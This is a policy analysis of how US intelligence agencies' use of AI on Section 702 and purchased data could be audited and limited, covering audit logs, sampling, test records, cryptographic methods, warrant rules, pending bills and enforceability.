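Agencies could ask staff to report their own violations, but the evidence that this works is poor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined FBI "assessments", preliminary inquiries that agents can open without any particular evidence of a crime. GAO's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026) found that the bureau relies on staff to report their own breaches of the rules for assessments. The FBI acknowledged that this probably undercounts breaches, but it had not examined whether other tools could find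 more. The report is marked "for official use only", but the Cato Institute has a copy online.

That report doesn't cover Section 702 searches, but the inspector general's figures on them support the same conclusion. In the year after RISAA, department lawyers found 127 improper U.S.-person queries, while field offices themselves reported only four others. Some agents may have seen no need to report mistakes that auditors were about to find. Even so, if a limit on AI relied on analysts to report their own violations, very few would probably come to light.

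PCLOB was designed to provide a more independent check, but it has only one member, Beth Williams, a Republican, and needs three for a quorum. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that President Trump pushed out its three Democrats in 2025. Williams is the only member who appears on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page, which has entries up to September 2026.

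Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A district judge ruled in their favour, but an appeals panel put their reinstatement on hold, and the full court declined to reconsider the hold in July 2025 (MLex's *US appeals court denies en banc rehearing of stay on PCLOB firings* (2025)). The case still appeared undecided in November 2026, when James argued for the board's independence in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026). Their case has probably been weaker since June, when the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may freely fire members of independent agencies (Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*).

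In *Watching the Watchers*, LeBlanc told Hendrix that the board cannot issue its own reports or guidance without a quorum. Its staff can still issue them. Civil liberties groups dismissed the staff's favourable April 2026 report on Section 702 as the work of a single member who sides with the intelligence agencies. But in another report the staff concluded that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats "lacks rigor and clarity". The staff could examine how agencies use AI, though their findings would carry less weight than those of a board with members from both parties.

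PCLOB notes that outside advisers, called amici curiae, must now take part in the surveillance court's annual reviews of the Section 702 certifications, and the court can choose people with technical expertise. They could ask how an AI system finds messages, but would need access to test the answer.

The Biden administration's 2024 framework of general rules for AI in national security called for assessments of risk and impact, but the Trump administration rescinded it. There was probably still no public replacement in July 2026, when Just Security referred to "whatever replaces it", and none appears to have come out since.

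Suppliers can't fill these gaps, even when they can read the prompts. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) asks whether an intelligence agency outside OpenAI's contract could have another part of the department run a task for it. The prompt would come from an authorised user, and OpenAI might never learn who wanted the answer.

### What should an AI log record?

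An audit log is a record that software writes automatically whenever someone uses a system. The FBI's auditors use these logs to check, among other things, whether a search term matches the one an attorney approved and whether the agent then sorted, filtered or searched within the results. A log of AI use would also have to record everything the model did between the question and the answer.

The NSA analyst fears an attack on the US consulate in Istanbul and asks a model, "Who is organising the protest?" The table shows what a log could record if the model found the woman in Ohio, searched for her and named her.

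| Field | Entry in this example | Problems it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| User, and anyone the user is acting for | An NSA analyst, for her own unit | Use by untrained staff, or for an agency that the contract excludes |
| Stated purpose | Possible attack on the consulate | No foreign intelligence purpose, or one reason pasted into hundreds of requests |
| Prompt | "Who is organising the protest?" | A question that doesn't fit the purpose, such as one about somebody's marriage |
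| Data sources opened | Raw Section 702 messages | Data the user has no right to see, or purchased records that the contract forbids |
| Search terms the model wrote | "bus", "whistle" and the woman's email address | A U.S.-person query without a lawyer's approval |
| Documents retrieved | Reference numbers of 50 messages | A search that was too broad, or messages the agency should have deleted |
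| Americans named in the answer | The woman in Ohio | Repeated discovery of Americans by analysts who never entered their names |
| Later use | A report to the FBI with her name | Unnecessary naming, or a file on her that outlasts the deletion deadline |

The log field that lists Americans named in the AI's answer would add the most to existing records, because the NSA's querying procedures require no record when a broad search leads to an American. Naming an American may be lawful, but if one analyst's "foreign" questions produced the names of 300 Americans in a month, an auditor has a reason to read the questions.

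This field is also one of the hardest to fill in correctly, because the software has to determine who is American. The field should therefore also list everyone whose nationality is unknown. Otherwise an agency could improve its figures by failing to identify people.

Recording data sources matters most for bulk and purchased data, where an analyst may never enter anyone's name. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command buying location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 percent of those users were American, the data would cover nearly a million Americans. An auditor reading a log of search terms alone might see only a place and a date, but a list of sources would show that the model had opened that data set.

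Analysts should have to state their purpose before they see the AI's answer. FBI agents don't have to write down their reasons for searches on foreigners. The inspector general found that when auditors ask about such a search weeks or months later, the agent may have forgotten why he ran it. Many AI prompts would also appear to be about foreigners, including the one about the protest.

The log should come from the software that gives the model its data, because a model's own account of what it did may be incomplete or wrong. Just Security points out that there is no reliable way to check a model's reasoning by looking inside it as it works. An auditor can still compare the messages the model received with the answer it gave.

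Later use is the field most likely to be incomplete. Software can record that an analyst exported an answer or put it in a report, but not that she read a name on the screen and mentioned it to a colleague.

People could not read all these entries. Justice Department lawyers reviewed 9,089 U.S.-person queries in a year, or about 175 a week. If 1,000 analysts each gave a model 20 prompts a day, they would create 20,000 entries daily. Software would have to check every entry for simple faults, such as a missing approval, and people would read a random sample and the entries that look most serious.

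The FBI's auditors have built something similar for training. Their Query Assistant, which was due to launch in August 2025, rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk. It detects likely signs of a U.S. person, such as an American passport number, and can compare the search with past violations. Some FBI staff worried that agents would trust its scores too much or abandon proper searches that it marked as risky. An automated check of AI logs could also misjudge entries, so auditors would need to sample the ones it had passed.

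Adding such a log to old software may be expensive or impossible. FBI witnesses described the bureau's main search system as "antiquated" and "brittle", and some changes to it are impossible. The bureau plans to replace the system but has not set a precise date. Building the log into the replacement from the start should be much easier.

### What can a sample show?

Suppose auditors draw a random sample of 4,732 searches from a much larger log and find that 31 broke the rules. The failure rate in the sample is 31 ÷ 4,732, or 0.66 percent. The rate in the whole log may differ because of chance, and a standard formula gives a rough 95 percent interval:

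rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ sample size)

The failure rate here is 0.66 percent, plus or minus 0.23, or roughly 0.4 to 0.9 percent. A sample four times as large with the same failure rate would halve the margin, narrowing the range to about 0.5 to 0.8 percent.

But the interval covers only errors from chance. It doesn't account for searches that the auditors misjudged or that were missing from the log.

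Now suppose that the 4,732 searches are the entire log. There is no sampling error, because the auditors have checked every entry. But suppose the system also ran 1,000 searches that it never recorded. The true failure rate could then be anywhere from 0.5 percent (31 ÷ 5,732), if all of those searches were proper, to 18 percent (1,031 ÷ 5,732), if none were.

| Unrecorded searches | Lowest possible failure rate | Highest possible failure rate |
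|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66% | 0.66% |
| 100 | 0.64% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.54% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 0.32% | 52% |

To narrow these ranges, auditors would need other evidence about the searches missing from the log, such as interviews or records from another system. Checking more of the logged searches would not narrow them.

A single compliance rate can hide differences between rules, as it would for the FBI's participants filter, which left no record of its use. Justice Department lawyers reasoned that most uses of the filter would have met the query standard if the original search did, because the filter only narrowed its results. If they are right, the share of filter searches without a good reason was probably low. But agents who used the filter to search for Americans probably had no approval or written justification, so the failure rate for the rules requiring them could have been close to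 100 percent.

Auditors can look for missing records by comparing two independent counts. Suppose a database released 61,000 messages to an AI system in a day, but the AI log accounts for only 60,200. The other 800 need an explanation. This works only if the database keeps its own count and the people who run the AI system can't change that count.

The FBI has since fixed the gap in its own system. It rebuilt the filter so that each use counts as a query and brings up the usual prompts. It switched the filter back on later in 2025, after Justice Department lawyers found that the new version complied.

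Random samples are also bad at finding rare abuse. Suppose a log contains 100,000 requests, and 50 of them come from an analyst using the model to track a former girlfriend. A random sample of 500 requests has about a 22 percent chance of including any of those 50. Auditors would do better to add targeted checks, such as one for users who repeatedly ask about the same American.

### Planted records and replayed prompts

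Auditors could run some tests on invented cases where they already know the right answer. They could add fictional people to a copy of a database, including an American who writes to a foreign target, and have a tester ask the model about the target. They would then check whether the model named the American, whether the system requested approval when it should have, and whether the log recorded what happened.

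Testers could also estimate how many violations the auditors miss by secretly running improper searches. Suppose the auditors catch 80 out of 100 test searches. If they catch real violations at the same rate, and they found 31, there were about 39 real violations in total. This estimate depends on how closely the tests resemble real misconduct. An analyst trying to hide a search may be much harder to catch than a tester who leaves out an approval.

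Just Security argues that Congress should make agencies demonstrate that the rules on searching, masking and deletion still work when they use language models. Agencies could test this directly by planting records of invented people. The main difficulty would be building realistic test data and keeping it up to date. Planting the records in the live database would test the real system, but an analyst might mistake an invented person for a genuine threat and send officers to investigate. Using a separate copy of the database would avoid that danger, but the copy may lack the feature that causes the rules to fail in the live system.

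Almost everyone the inspector general interviewed thought FBI staff would benefit from a practice environment where they could try out searches safely. Some thought it would also help find features that might break the rules. The FBI's current system can't support such an environment, but its replacement might.

An auditor can test a limit by replaying a real prompt from the log with a correspondent's US passport changed to a Turkish one. If a contract bans the analysis of Americans' messages, the model should refuse the original prompt or ask for approval, and answer the altered one.

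The auditor needs to run each version more than once, because a model can give materially different answers to the same question. Suppose the auditor runs each version 20 times. If the model refuses 12 times for the American and 3 times for the Turk, nationality probably made a difference. If it refuses 12 times for the American and 11 for the Turk, the results aren't good evidence that nationality mattered.

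To replay a case fairly, an auditor needs the same model version, settings and documents as in the original run, so the agency has to store them or be able to restore them. If the auditor changes only a passport, other clues to nationality remain, such as an Ohio phone number, but changing them all makes the mailbox rather different from the original. Replay also intrudes on privacy, because the system processes real people's messages again and an auditor may read them. If the original messages have reached their deletion date, keeping them just for replay would defeat the purpose of deleting them.

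### Inspectors who can use the system

Cleared inspectors from outside the agency could sit down with analysts, try the software and ask why a particular feature exists. They could notice a function that isn't recorded in the log, as Justice Department lawyers have done at the FBI. They could also compare what analysts say about their work with the database records.

Such inspectors would need their own access. The inspector general obtained many documents and interviewed 26 people, but did not assess individual searches. The office's previous review of the FBI's use of Section 702 dates from 2012, and an AI system can change several times in a month. Inspections would therefore have to be frequent to be useful, and inspectors would have to understand both surveillance law and software. Few people with both skills also have the necessary clearance, and training and paying them would cost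 far more than running automated checks.

Independence is harder to secure. An inspector who works for the agency can lose his job for finding too much, and PCLOB's recent history suggests that a separate body is vulnerable too. The surveillance court could appoint technical advisers, whom the president does not employ, and order the government to let them test a system. But the court has no role in collection abroad under Executive Order 12333, so these tests would leave out some of the largest data sets.

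### What can cryptography prove?

Cryptography can let people check certain facts about secret data without seeing the data. In *Estimating Incidental Collection in Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2022), Princeton computer scientists Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer proposed a way to use it to estimate how many people in the United States appear in Section 702 collection, a figure that intelligence officials have said they can't produce. The NSA knows which accounts appear in the messages it has collected, and email providers know roughly where their users are. The method combines this information without either side having to show its list to the other.

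The basic technique is private set intersection, which finds how much two lists overlap without revealing the rest of either list. In a simplified version with one provider:

1. The NSA scrambles each email address on its list with a secret key, and the provider does the same with the addresses of its users in the United States.
2. They exchange the scrambled lists, and each scrambles the other's list again with its own key.
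3. An address on both lists now has the same doubly scrambled form, because the order of the keys doesn't matter.
4. They shuffle the lists and count the matches.

A small example shows that the order doesn't matter. Suppose the Ohio woman's address becomes the number 5. The NSA's secret key is 3, so it raises 5 to the power of 3, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder, which is 10. The provider's key is 7, so it raises 10 to the power of 7, divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 14. If the provider goes first, it turns 5 into 17, and the NSA then turns 17 into 14. Real systems use much larger numbers, so that nobody can feasibly work backwards to the address.

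Kulshrestha and Mayer's full protocol combines lists from several providers and adds up encrypted numbers, revealing only the total. They found it could handle data on the scale of Section 702.

The total would be based on people's location, not their citizenship. Providers would have to take part, and an agency could lower the total by leaving accounts off its list, so an inspector would still need to check the list. Even with these flaws, a count would be much better than none.

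An agency could adapt the method to AI by using the accounts of people named in a model's answers instead of the accounts of everyone in the collected messages. The agency could then estimate how many people in the United States were named in the answers, but it could not tell from this whether the analyst had a good reason to ask.

In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), Jonathan Frankle and four colleagues describe a system for auditing the sealed surveillance orders of ordinary federal courts. A judge who issues an order also publishes a cryptographic commitment, which hides the order's contents but prevents the judge from later swapping it for a different one. Police and companies publish commitments for their own steps. They can then prove that their actions are consistent with the order by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing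 the facts behind it. Courts can also calculate joint statistics without showing each other their cases.

Part of this would be fairly easy to apply to an AI log. Each night the agency could publish a fingerprint of that day's log, a short string of characters that software calculates from every entry. If someone later deleted the entry about the woman in Ohio, the log would no longer match its fingerprint, and an inspector with access to the log could tell that it had changed. But the fingerprint would not help the inspector detect searches that were never logged, or false reasons given for those that were.

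*Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, a 2021 paper by Matthew Green, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Gijs Van Laer, deals more directly with missing records. It describes systems in which investigators can decrypt a message only after a trace of the warrant appears on a public ledger. These designs are for encrypted communications and would be hard to impose on an agency that already holds readable copies. Still, an agency could apply the principle to AI by storing messages in encrypted form and releasing the key to a model only once the log entry exists.

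### Secrecy, sensitive logs and audit fatigue

Intelligence officials could object that a complete AI log would show a foreign spy whom the NSA is watching, what it wants to know and which sources it has. That risk is a good reason to keep the log on a classified network and restrict who can read it, but a weak reason not to keep one, since the databases behind the model already contain the same secrets. The public would need only totals, such as the number of answers that named Americans. ODNI has published similar figures on searches for years.

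A log of everyone a model has named could itself endanger Americans, because it would list people who had come to the attention of intelligence analysts, along with the reasons. A later administration could search it for journalists or political opponents. The NSA's 2024 procedures exclude searches of user-activity records from the definition of a query, so government lawyers might argue that looking up the Ohio woman in an AI log needs no approval.

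The log would therefore need its own search rules. It could store a code instead of her name, with a separate office holding the key, and every search of the log could create another entry. The agency would also have to decide when to delete entries. Deleting them after a few months would protect the people in them, but could destroy evidence of a violation that nobody had noticed yet. Violations in the FBI's worst period often went undiscovered for more than a year, so keeping entries for a few years would be safer for the audit, though worse for privacy.

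FBI staff raise a different objection, which some call "audit fatigue". Both the Justice Department and the FBI's internal auditors may contact an agent about the same search. An AI log could make this worse if every answer that named an American led to another round of emails.

The evidence that audits deter useful searches is mostly hearsay, and some people who run searches said that answering auditors' questions was not a significant burden. But the FBI's auditors do duplicate some work by the department's lawyers, and the inspector general agreed that this may waste resources. He suggested that the FBI's auditors concentrate on what the lawyers don't cover.

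The two teams have already reduced some of the overlap. Department lawyers check the FBI auditors' worksheet before contacting an agent, in case he has already answered the question. A good AI log would reduce the overlap further, because it would record the prompt, the approval and the messages retrieved. Auditors would then need to contact the analyst mainly when her stated purpose didn't fit her prompt.

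## Would a differently drawn limit hold better?

Better audits can't fix a rule that doesn't cover what analysts do with a model. A ban on surveillance of Americans may not apply to messages an agency already holds, and enforcing it requires knowing who is American. Congress or a company could instead require a warrant to read Americans' messages, restrict what AI may do, restrict which data it may use, or protect people of every nationality.

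| Rule | Does it cover data already collected? | Can auditors see compliance? | What useful work would it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warrant to read Americans' messages | Yes, when someone looks for an American | Partly, because courts see applications but not searches made without one | Reading an American's messages on a hunch |
| No AI profiles or mass searches without an approved subject | Yes, whatever its source | Fairly well, if the logs are complete | Some searches for unknown spies and plotters |
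| No raw foreign or purchased data for AI unless Americans' records are removed | Yes | Easily for a total ban, poorly for a filter | Much translation and summarising of intercepted mail |
| The same limits for every nationality | Yes, if it governs use as well as collection | Fairly well, if analysts record their reasons | Analysis of foreigners with little intelligence value |

### A warrant to read Americans' messages

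The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) describes the main court case on this question. In September 2011 the authorities arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident, as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence. The government revealed only after the sentencing that some of its evidence came from earlier warrantless collection under Section 702. He withdrew his plea, failed to get the evidence excluded, pleaded guilty again and appealed.

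In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the government needs no warrant to collect an American's emails to a foreign target. But it treated a later search of the database for that American as a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, which must be reasonable in itself. The judges relied partly on *Riley v. California*, in which the Supreme Court held that police who lawfully seize a phone still need a warrant to search it. They also worried that letting agents search such a large database for anyone they liked would resemble a "general warrant". They didn't know enough about the searches for Hasbajrami to decide whether they were reasonable, so they sent the case back to the trial court.

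In a December 2024 decision, made public the next month, the district court ruled that such searches presumptively need a warrant. The government argued that they fell under an exception for foreign intelligence. The judge accepted that their purpose went beyond ordinary law enforcement, but found no sign that getting a warrant would have hindered the investigation, since agents had run the searches over many months. She held that the searches were unconstitutional and would have been unreasonable even if the exception applied.

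Hasbajrami's conviction stood anyway. The agents had followed court-approved rules in good faith, so the judge let prosecutors keep the evidence. The Second Circuit heard a further appeal on 28 April 2026, according to the ACLU (2026), which had urged the court to uphold the warrant requirement. The court does not appear to have ruled since.

The surveillance court judges the programme's rules as a whole, and held in 2024 that an individual search needs no warrant. This approach suits a court that rarely sees individual searches, but it lets the FBI read the Ohio woman's emails even if no judge has considered whether there was a good reason to read hers. The Second Circuit's view that each search must be reasonable is more convincing on that point, although a reasonable search doesn't necessarily require a warrant.

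Even if Hasbajrami wins, the surveillance court could keep approving warrantless searches. The Congressional Research Service notes that trial courts within the Second Circuit could then exclude the resulting evidence. Excluding evidence would affect FBI agents who hope to prosecute someone, but would do little to restrain an NSA analyst whose work is never used in court.

#### Would a warrant rule miss threats?

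Intelligence officials say they often search for an American at the start of an inquiry, when they "may not have probable cause". FBI Director Kash Patel told senators at his confirmation hearing that seeking warrants in real time was incompatible with protecting the public.

Supporters of a warrant rule say emergency exceptions would address the concern about speed. Most proposals would also let agents search without a warrant if a potential victim consents, such as a company under attack by foreign hackers. Goitein (2026), a Brennan Center lawyer who testified to the Senate in favour of a warrant rule, cites PCLOB's 2023 finding that it had received "little justification" for the value of nearly 5 million FBI searches. The government had offered only a few examples of useful searches, and in each it apparently could have obtained a warrant or consent, or relied on an emergency exception.

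Courts might also be able to handle the number of applications. Under most proposals, an agent could check whether an American had been in contact with a target before asking a court for permission to read anything. Based on government figures, this check would probably eliminate 98 percent of applications, leaving about 110 for the FBI's 5,518 searches in 2024.

That estimate may be too low, because the 98 percent figure comes from a period when the FBI ran huge batches of searches on people with no known foreign contacts. The FBI now runs fewer searches and probably chooses them better, so a larger share should return something. If one in five did, the FBI's 7,413 searches in 2025 would have required nearly 1,500 applications, not counting those from other agencies.

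The exceptions don't fully answer the point about probable cause. Suppose the FBI receives a vague tip that the woman in Ohio is helping the man in Istanbul buy restricted electronics. Nobody is in immediate danger, and asking for her consent would alert her. Agents could learn that the two had corresponded but couldn't search for and read her emails. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) argues that agents with adequate reason to suspect an American would probably have enough for a warrant, but a vague tip doesn't give them adequate reason.

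So the rule would hinder investigations, but less than officials' warnings suggest, because agents could still use customs records, interviews and other ordinary methods. They could also keep reading the target's mail for foreign intelligence, and Goitein says they could share any evidence against an American that they found while doing so.

The House of Representatives rejected a warrant amendment in April 2024 on a 212–212 tie. Its supporters have since gained another argument. Wyden (2026) said in *Wyden Warns of AI-Powered Surveillance and Calls for Reforms to FISA* that the FBI's "sensitive" searches more than tripled in the first year of the current Trump administration, and that the bureau refused to explain why. The category is broad, so the increase isn't proof of political spying, but a judge would be a more independent check on such searches than an administration appointee.

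#### Would the rule cover AI?

The main reform bill, the U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), defines a query to include "manual or automated means" and retrieval from a smaller set of messages that an earlier search produced. That should cover the FBI's participants filter and search terms that a model writes for itself. The bill is better designed than a warrant rule that applied only when someone typed an American's name, which would miss much of what a model can do.

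Under the bill, any federal employee would need a warrant, an individual FISA order or an exception before reading the results of a search that used a term tied to a protected person or had "a significant purpose" of finding information about one. An analyst who asked a model "Which Americans are organising the protest?" would therefore need one of these before reading the messages, even though she had named nobody. The bill would also protect foreigners in the United States, including the German student in Chicago.

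If she asked only "Who is organising the protest?" because she feared an attack on the consulate, the warrant rule probably wouldn't apply, and the model could still name the woman in Ohio. But the agency would have to record the search terms, the reason and the person responsible each time it ran a query, whoever the query concerned. For an automated search, the person responsible would be the employee who caused it. Auditors would then have a record of the search that led to the woman.

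Agencies may not follow a warrant rule, however. Until 2024, the FBI was required to get a court order for some criminal searches, and Goitein says it never complied. Between 2021 and April 2024, CIA staff ran more than 10,000 free-text searches that might have included Americans' details, though the surveillance court thought far fewer actually involved Americans. The software didn't prompt staff to say whether these searches included such details or to give a reason for them. Software without that kind of prompt won't alert staff that they need a warrant.

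### Limiting what the AI may do

A rule could instead forbid certain operations. For example, an agency could not use AI to build a profile of anyone, or to search a whole data set for suspicious people, unless an official had approved a named subject. This would apply to intercepted emails, purchased location records and public posts. It would also cover profiles that nobody had opened yet, which existing search rules may miss.

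The danger such a rule addresses is technically plausible. Wyden asked several leading AI companies whether agencies could use their products to analyse information collected in bulk on Americans, and he reported that none denied it. Their answers aren't evidence that an agency has used the products this way.

Auditors could check much of this without knowing anyone's nationality. If an analyst had approval to study one person and the model produced files on 600 people, auditors could see the difference in the log. Counting the files is much easier than determining which of those people are American.

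The hard part is defining a profile. A useful summary of the Istanbul mailbox might include a paragraph on each regular correspondent, and the paragraph on the woman in Ohio could mention her job, her debts and her husband's illness. One workable definition would cover any output that assembles personal details about someone other than the approved subject. An analyst could still get around it by asking 20 narrow questions and combining the answers herself, so auditors would need to review series of prompts as well as single ones.

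A rule requiring a named subject would not have stopped the NSA from finding Najibullah Zazi, because the agency found him by monitoring a known al-Qaeda address. But the rule would stop some other useful work, since analysts looking for unknown spies can't name them in advance. Accepting a specific plot or piece of malicious software as a subject would preserve many of these searches. It would also allow the question about the consulate, which might still expose an innocent organiser.

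No pending bill appears to contain this exact rule. A company could adopt it sooner, because it already has the power to forbid mass profiling in its contract.

### Keeping some data away from AI

A total ban on connecting AI to raw intercepted or purchased data would be simple to audit, because an inspector could check which databases the model can open and would not have to judge the purpose of any question. But the ban would also rule out some of the best uses of AI, such as translating a foreign general's emails or summarising a suspected arms dealer's mail.

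Agencies could keep those benefits if they removed Americans' records first, but they don't know which records are Americans'. Extrapolating from 2011 figures, Goitein estimates that the government collects close to a billion communications a year under Section 702, and she calls reviewing them all for Americans' information "literally impossible". If her estimate is right and each message took a minute to review, the work would occupy more than 8,000 people full time. Software could do it faster, but a good filter would probably need AI, so the rule would have to allow at least one AI system to read everything.

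A less ambitious version would let the model read only messages the target wrote. It would exclude the Ohio woman's emails, although the man's replies might quote them. It would also exclude instructions from his superiors, which may be the most valuable messages in the mailbox.

The case for a data limit is much stronger for purchased records, because an agency can refuse a data set full of Americans' records or require the seller to leave out phones located in the United States. *The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), from Representative Lofgren's office, says the bill would ban the federal government from buying Americans' data from brokers without a warrant. A ban on purchases wouldn't by itself cover data an agency had already bought, so Congress would also need a rule on deleting or using that data.

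### Protecting people regardless of nationality

*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out that a warrant rule for Americans' messages would not protect the man in Istanbul or his cousins. A rule that protected everyone would not require the model or its supplier to work out who was American. It would also protect citizens whom an agency wrongly presumes to be foreign, such as a naturalised American who lives abroad and writes in Turkish.

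A further argument comes from Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty the United States ratified in 1992, which prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with anyone's privacy. The US government maintains that the treaty doesn't bind it outside its territory, but the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, disagrees. In 2014 the committee urged the United States to ensure that surveillance was lawful, necessary and proportionate, whatever the nationality or location of the people affected. The committee can't compel the government to comply, and American courts generally don't let individuals sue under the treaty.

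Executive Order 14086 already adopts part of this approach. It requires electronic surveillance to be necessary for an approved intelligence priority and proportionate to it, and forbids surveillance meant to suppress dissent. People in designated countries can complain to an official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and then seek review by a special court inside the Justice Department. The order shows that US agencies can operate under some rules that apply to everyone.

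Congress has also moved the other way. RISAA requires agencies to enable searches of Section 702 data for all foreigners being processed for travel to the United States, even without grounds for suspicion. Goitein notes that the country issued more than 11 million visas in 2024. These searches can expose Americans too. If a Turkish student applies for a visa to stay with the woman in Ohio, a search for the student may bring up both sides of their correspondence.

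Intelligence officials can fairly object that foreign surveillance needs more latitude than police work. A foreign minister's negotiating plans are valuable even if he or she has committed no crime, and a foreign government won't obey an American search warrant. The Fourth Amendment also generally doesn't protect foreigners abroad. Requiring probable cause for everyone would end much of what the NSA does.

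A rule could protect Americans and foreigners equally without requiring a warrant for everyone. It could let an agency analyse the minister's mail but require a specific reason to profile his daughter's classmates. Auditors could check those reasons, as they already do for foreign targets. Goitein describes a review by NSA and Justice Department lawyers that found at least 571 targeting errors in one office, where staff had misunderstood their guidance. Many of the people selected weren't likely to have the intelligence the agency wanted. So rules that protect foreigners can be audited in practice, even if agencies sometimes break them.

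### Which bills would do any of this?

| Bill | Main sponsor | Introduced in 2026 | Limit on surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Surveillance Reform Act | Ron Wyden | 12 March | Warrants for Americans' messages and purchased data |
| AI Guardrails Act | Elissa Slotkin | 17 March | No domestic mass surveillance with AI by the Defense Department |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Kirsten Gillibrand | 2 June | No domestic surveillance of Americans with AI by the department |
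| HALO Act | Adam Schiff | 8 June | Safeguards against domestic mass surveillance with AI by the department |

None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Wyden's bill has Republican co-sponsors and a House version, and would renew Section 702 for four years in exchange for the reforms. It would also restrict searches of Americans' messages collected outside FISA, which matters because an agency that can't search one database freely may turn to another with weaker rules. Modern Action, a bill tracker, lists the bill's latest action as referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

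The bills on military AI are narrower. They should cover the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, but they generally wouldn't bind the FBI or the CIA. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office uses the phrase "domestic mass surveillance", which could cause the same disputes in a statute as in a contract unless the law defines it. Gillibrand's proposal, as NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* describes it, leaves out "mass", so it could protect a single American. MeriTalk's comparison describes a bill, apparently Schiff's, that would also cover the department's intelligence support to other agencies. That could stop an agency from avoiding the limit by asking the Pentagon to run a search on the agency's behalf.

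Senator Schiff's office tied his proposal to the annual defence bill in *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026). The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). Negotiators were still working on a joint text in mid-November, and it isn't clear whether the final version will limit AI surveillance.

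Any bill that hasn't passed will expire when the new Congress begins in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Reintroduced bills may have a better chance, because Democrats won both chambers in November. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants to renew Section 702 before January. Baratta reported that Himes expects "a very different 702" if Congress waits. Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. But President Trump could veto a bill that included a warrant rule.

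### Who could enforce a statute or a contract?

A statute would bind an agency no matter whose model it used, even one it built itself. A contract binds only the customer and the supplier, so if OpenAI refused to renew an agreement over surveillance, the Pentagon could turn to a company with looser terms.

The woman in Ohio probably couldn't enforce a contract either. She didn't sign it, and courts rarely let outsiders enforce government contracts unless the parties clearly meant to give them that right. The supplier could sue or end the contract, but it would have to discover the breach and risk losing a large customer. It might also struggle to show that a secret search of someone else's emails had cost it money.

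She would also have trouble suing under a statute. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups couldn't challenge Section 702 because they hadn't shown that the government had intercepted their messages or certainly would. The government can also ask courts to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, which may end a case. FISA allows lawsuits for damages over unlawful electronic surveillance, but a federal appeals court in California held in 2012 that this provision doesn't allow them against the government itself.

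Criminal defendants have a better chance, because prosecutors must tell them when they plan to use evidence from Section 702. Hasbajrami was told only after he had been sentenced, and the ACLU says the government also hid its use of the law in other cases. The duty concerns where the evidence came from, so prosecutors might not have to disclose that a language model had picked out the defendant. Most people whose messages an analyst reads are never charged and receive no notice.

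Wyden's bill would help somewhat. It addresses what counts as an injury in surveillance lawsuits and would bar the government from using wrongly accessed information in court. Its Republican co-sponsor, Mike Lee, has also called for "statutory penalties for privacy violations" in his office's *Lee Introduces Bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act*. But Congress can't remove the constitutional requirement that a plaintiff show a real injury, so people would still need some way to learn that an agency had searched for them.

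Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that letting either side of the contract, the Pentagon or a company, write the rules was a poor arrangement for a democracy (*AI's mass surveillance problem*). Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thought the department's existing AI policy was sufficient. But the department can change that policy, and an outsider generally can't sue to enforce it.

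Overall, a statute would be easier to enforce than a contract, mainly because judges, inspectors general and Congress could all act on a violation without the supplier's help. A contract's one practical advantage is speed. If the supplier runs the model in its own cloud and detects obvious misuse, it could cut off access the same day, while a lawsuit might take years.
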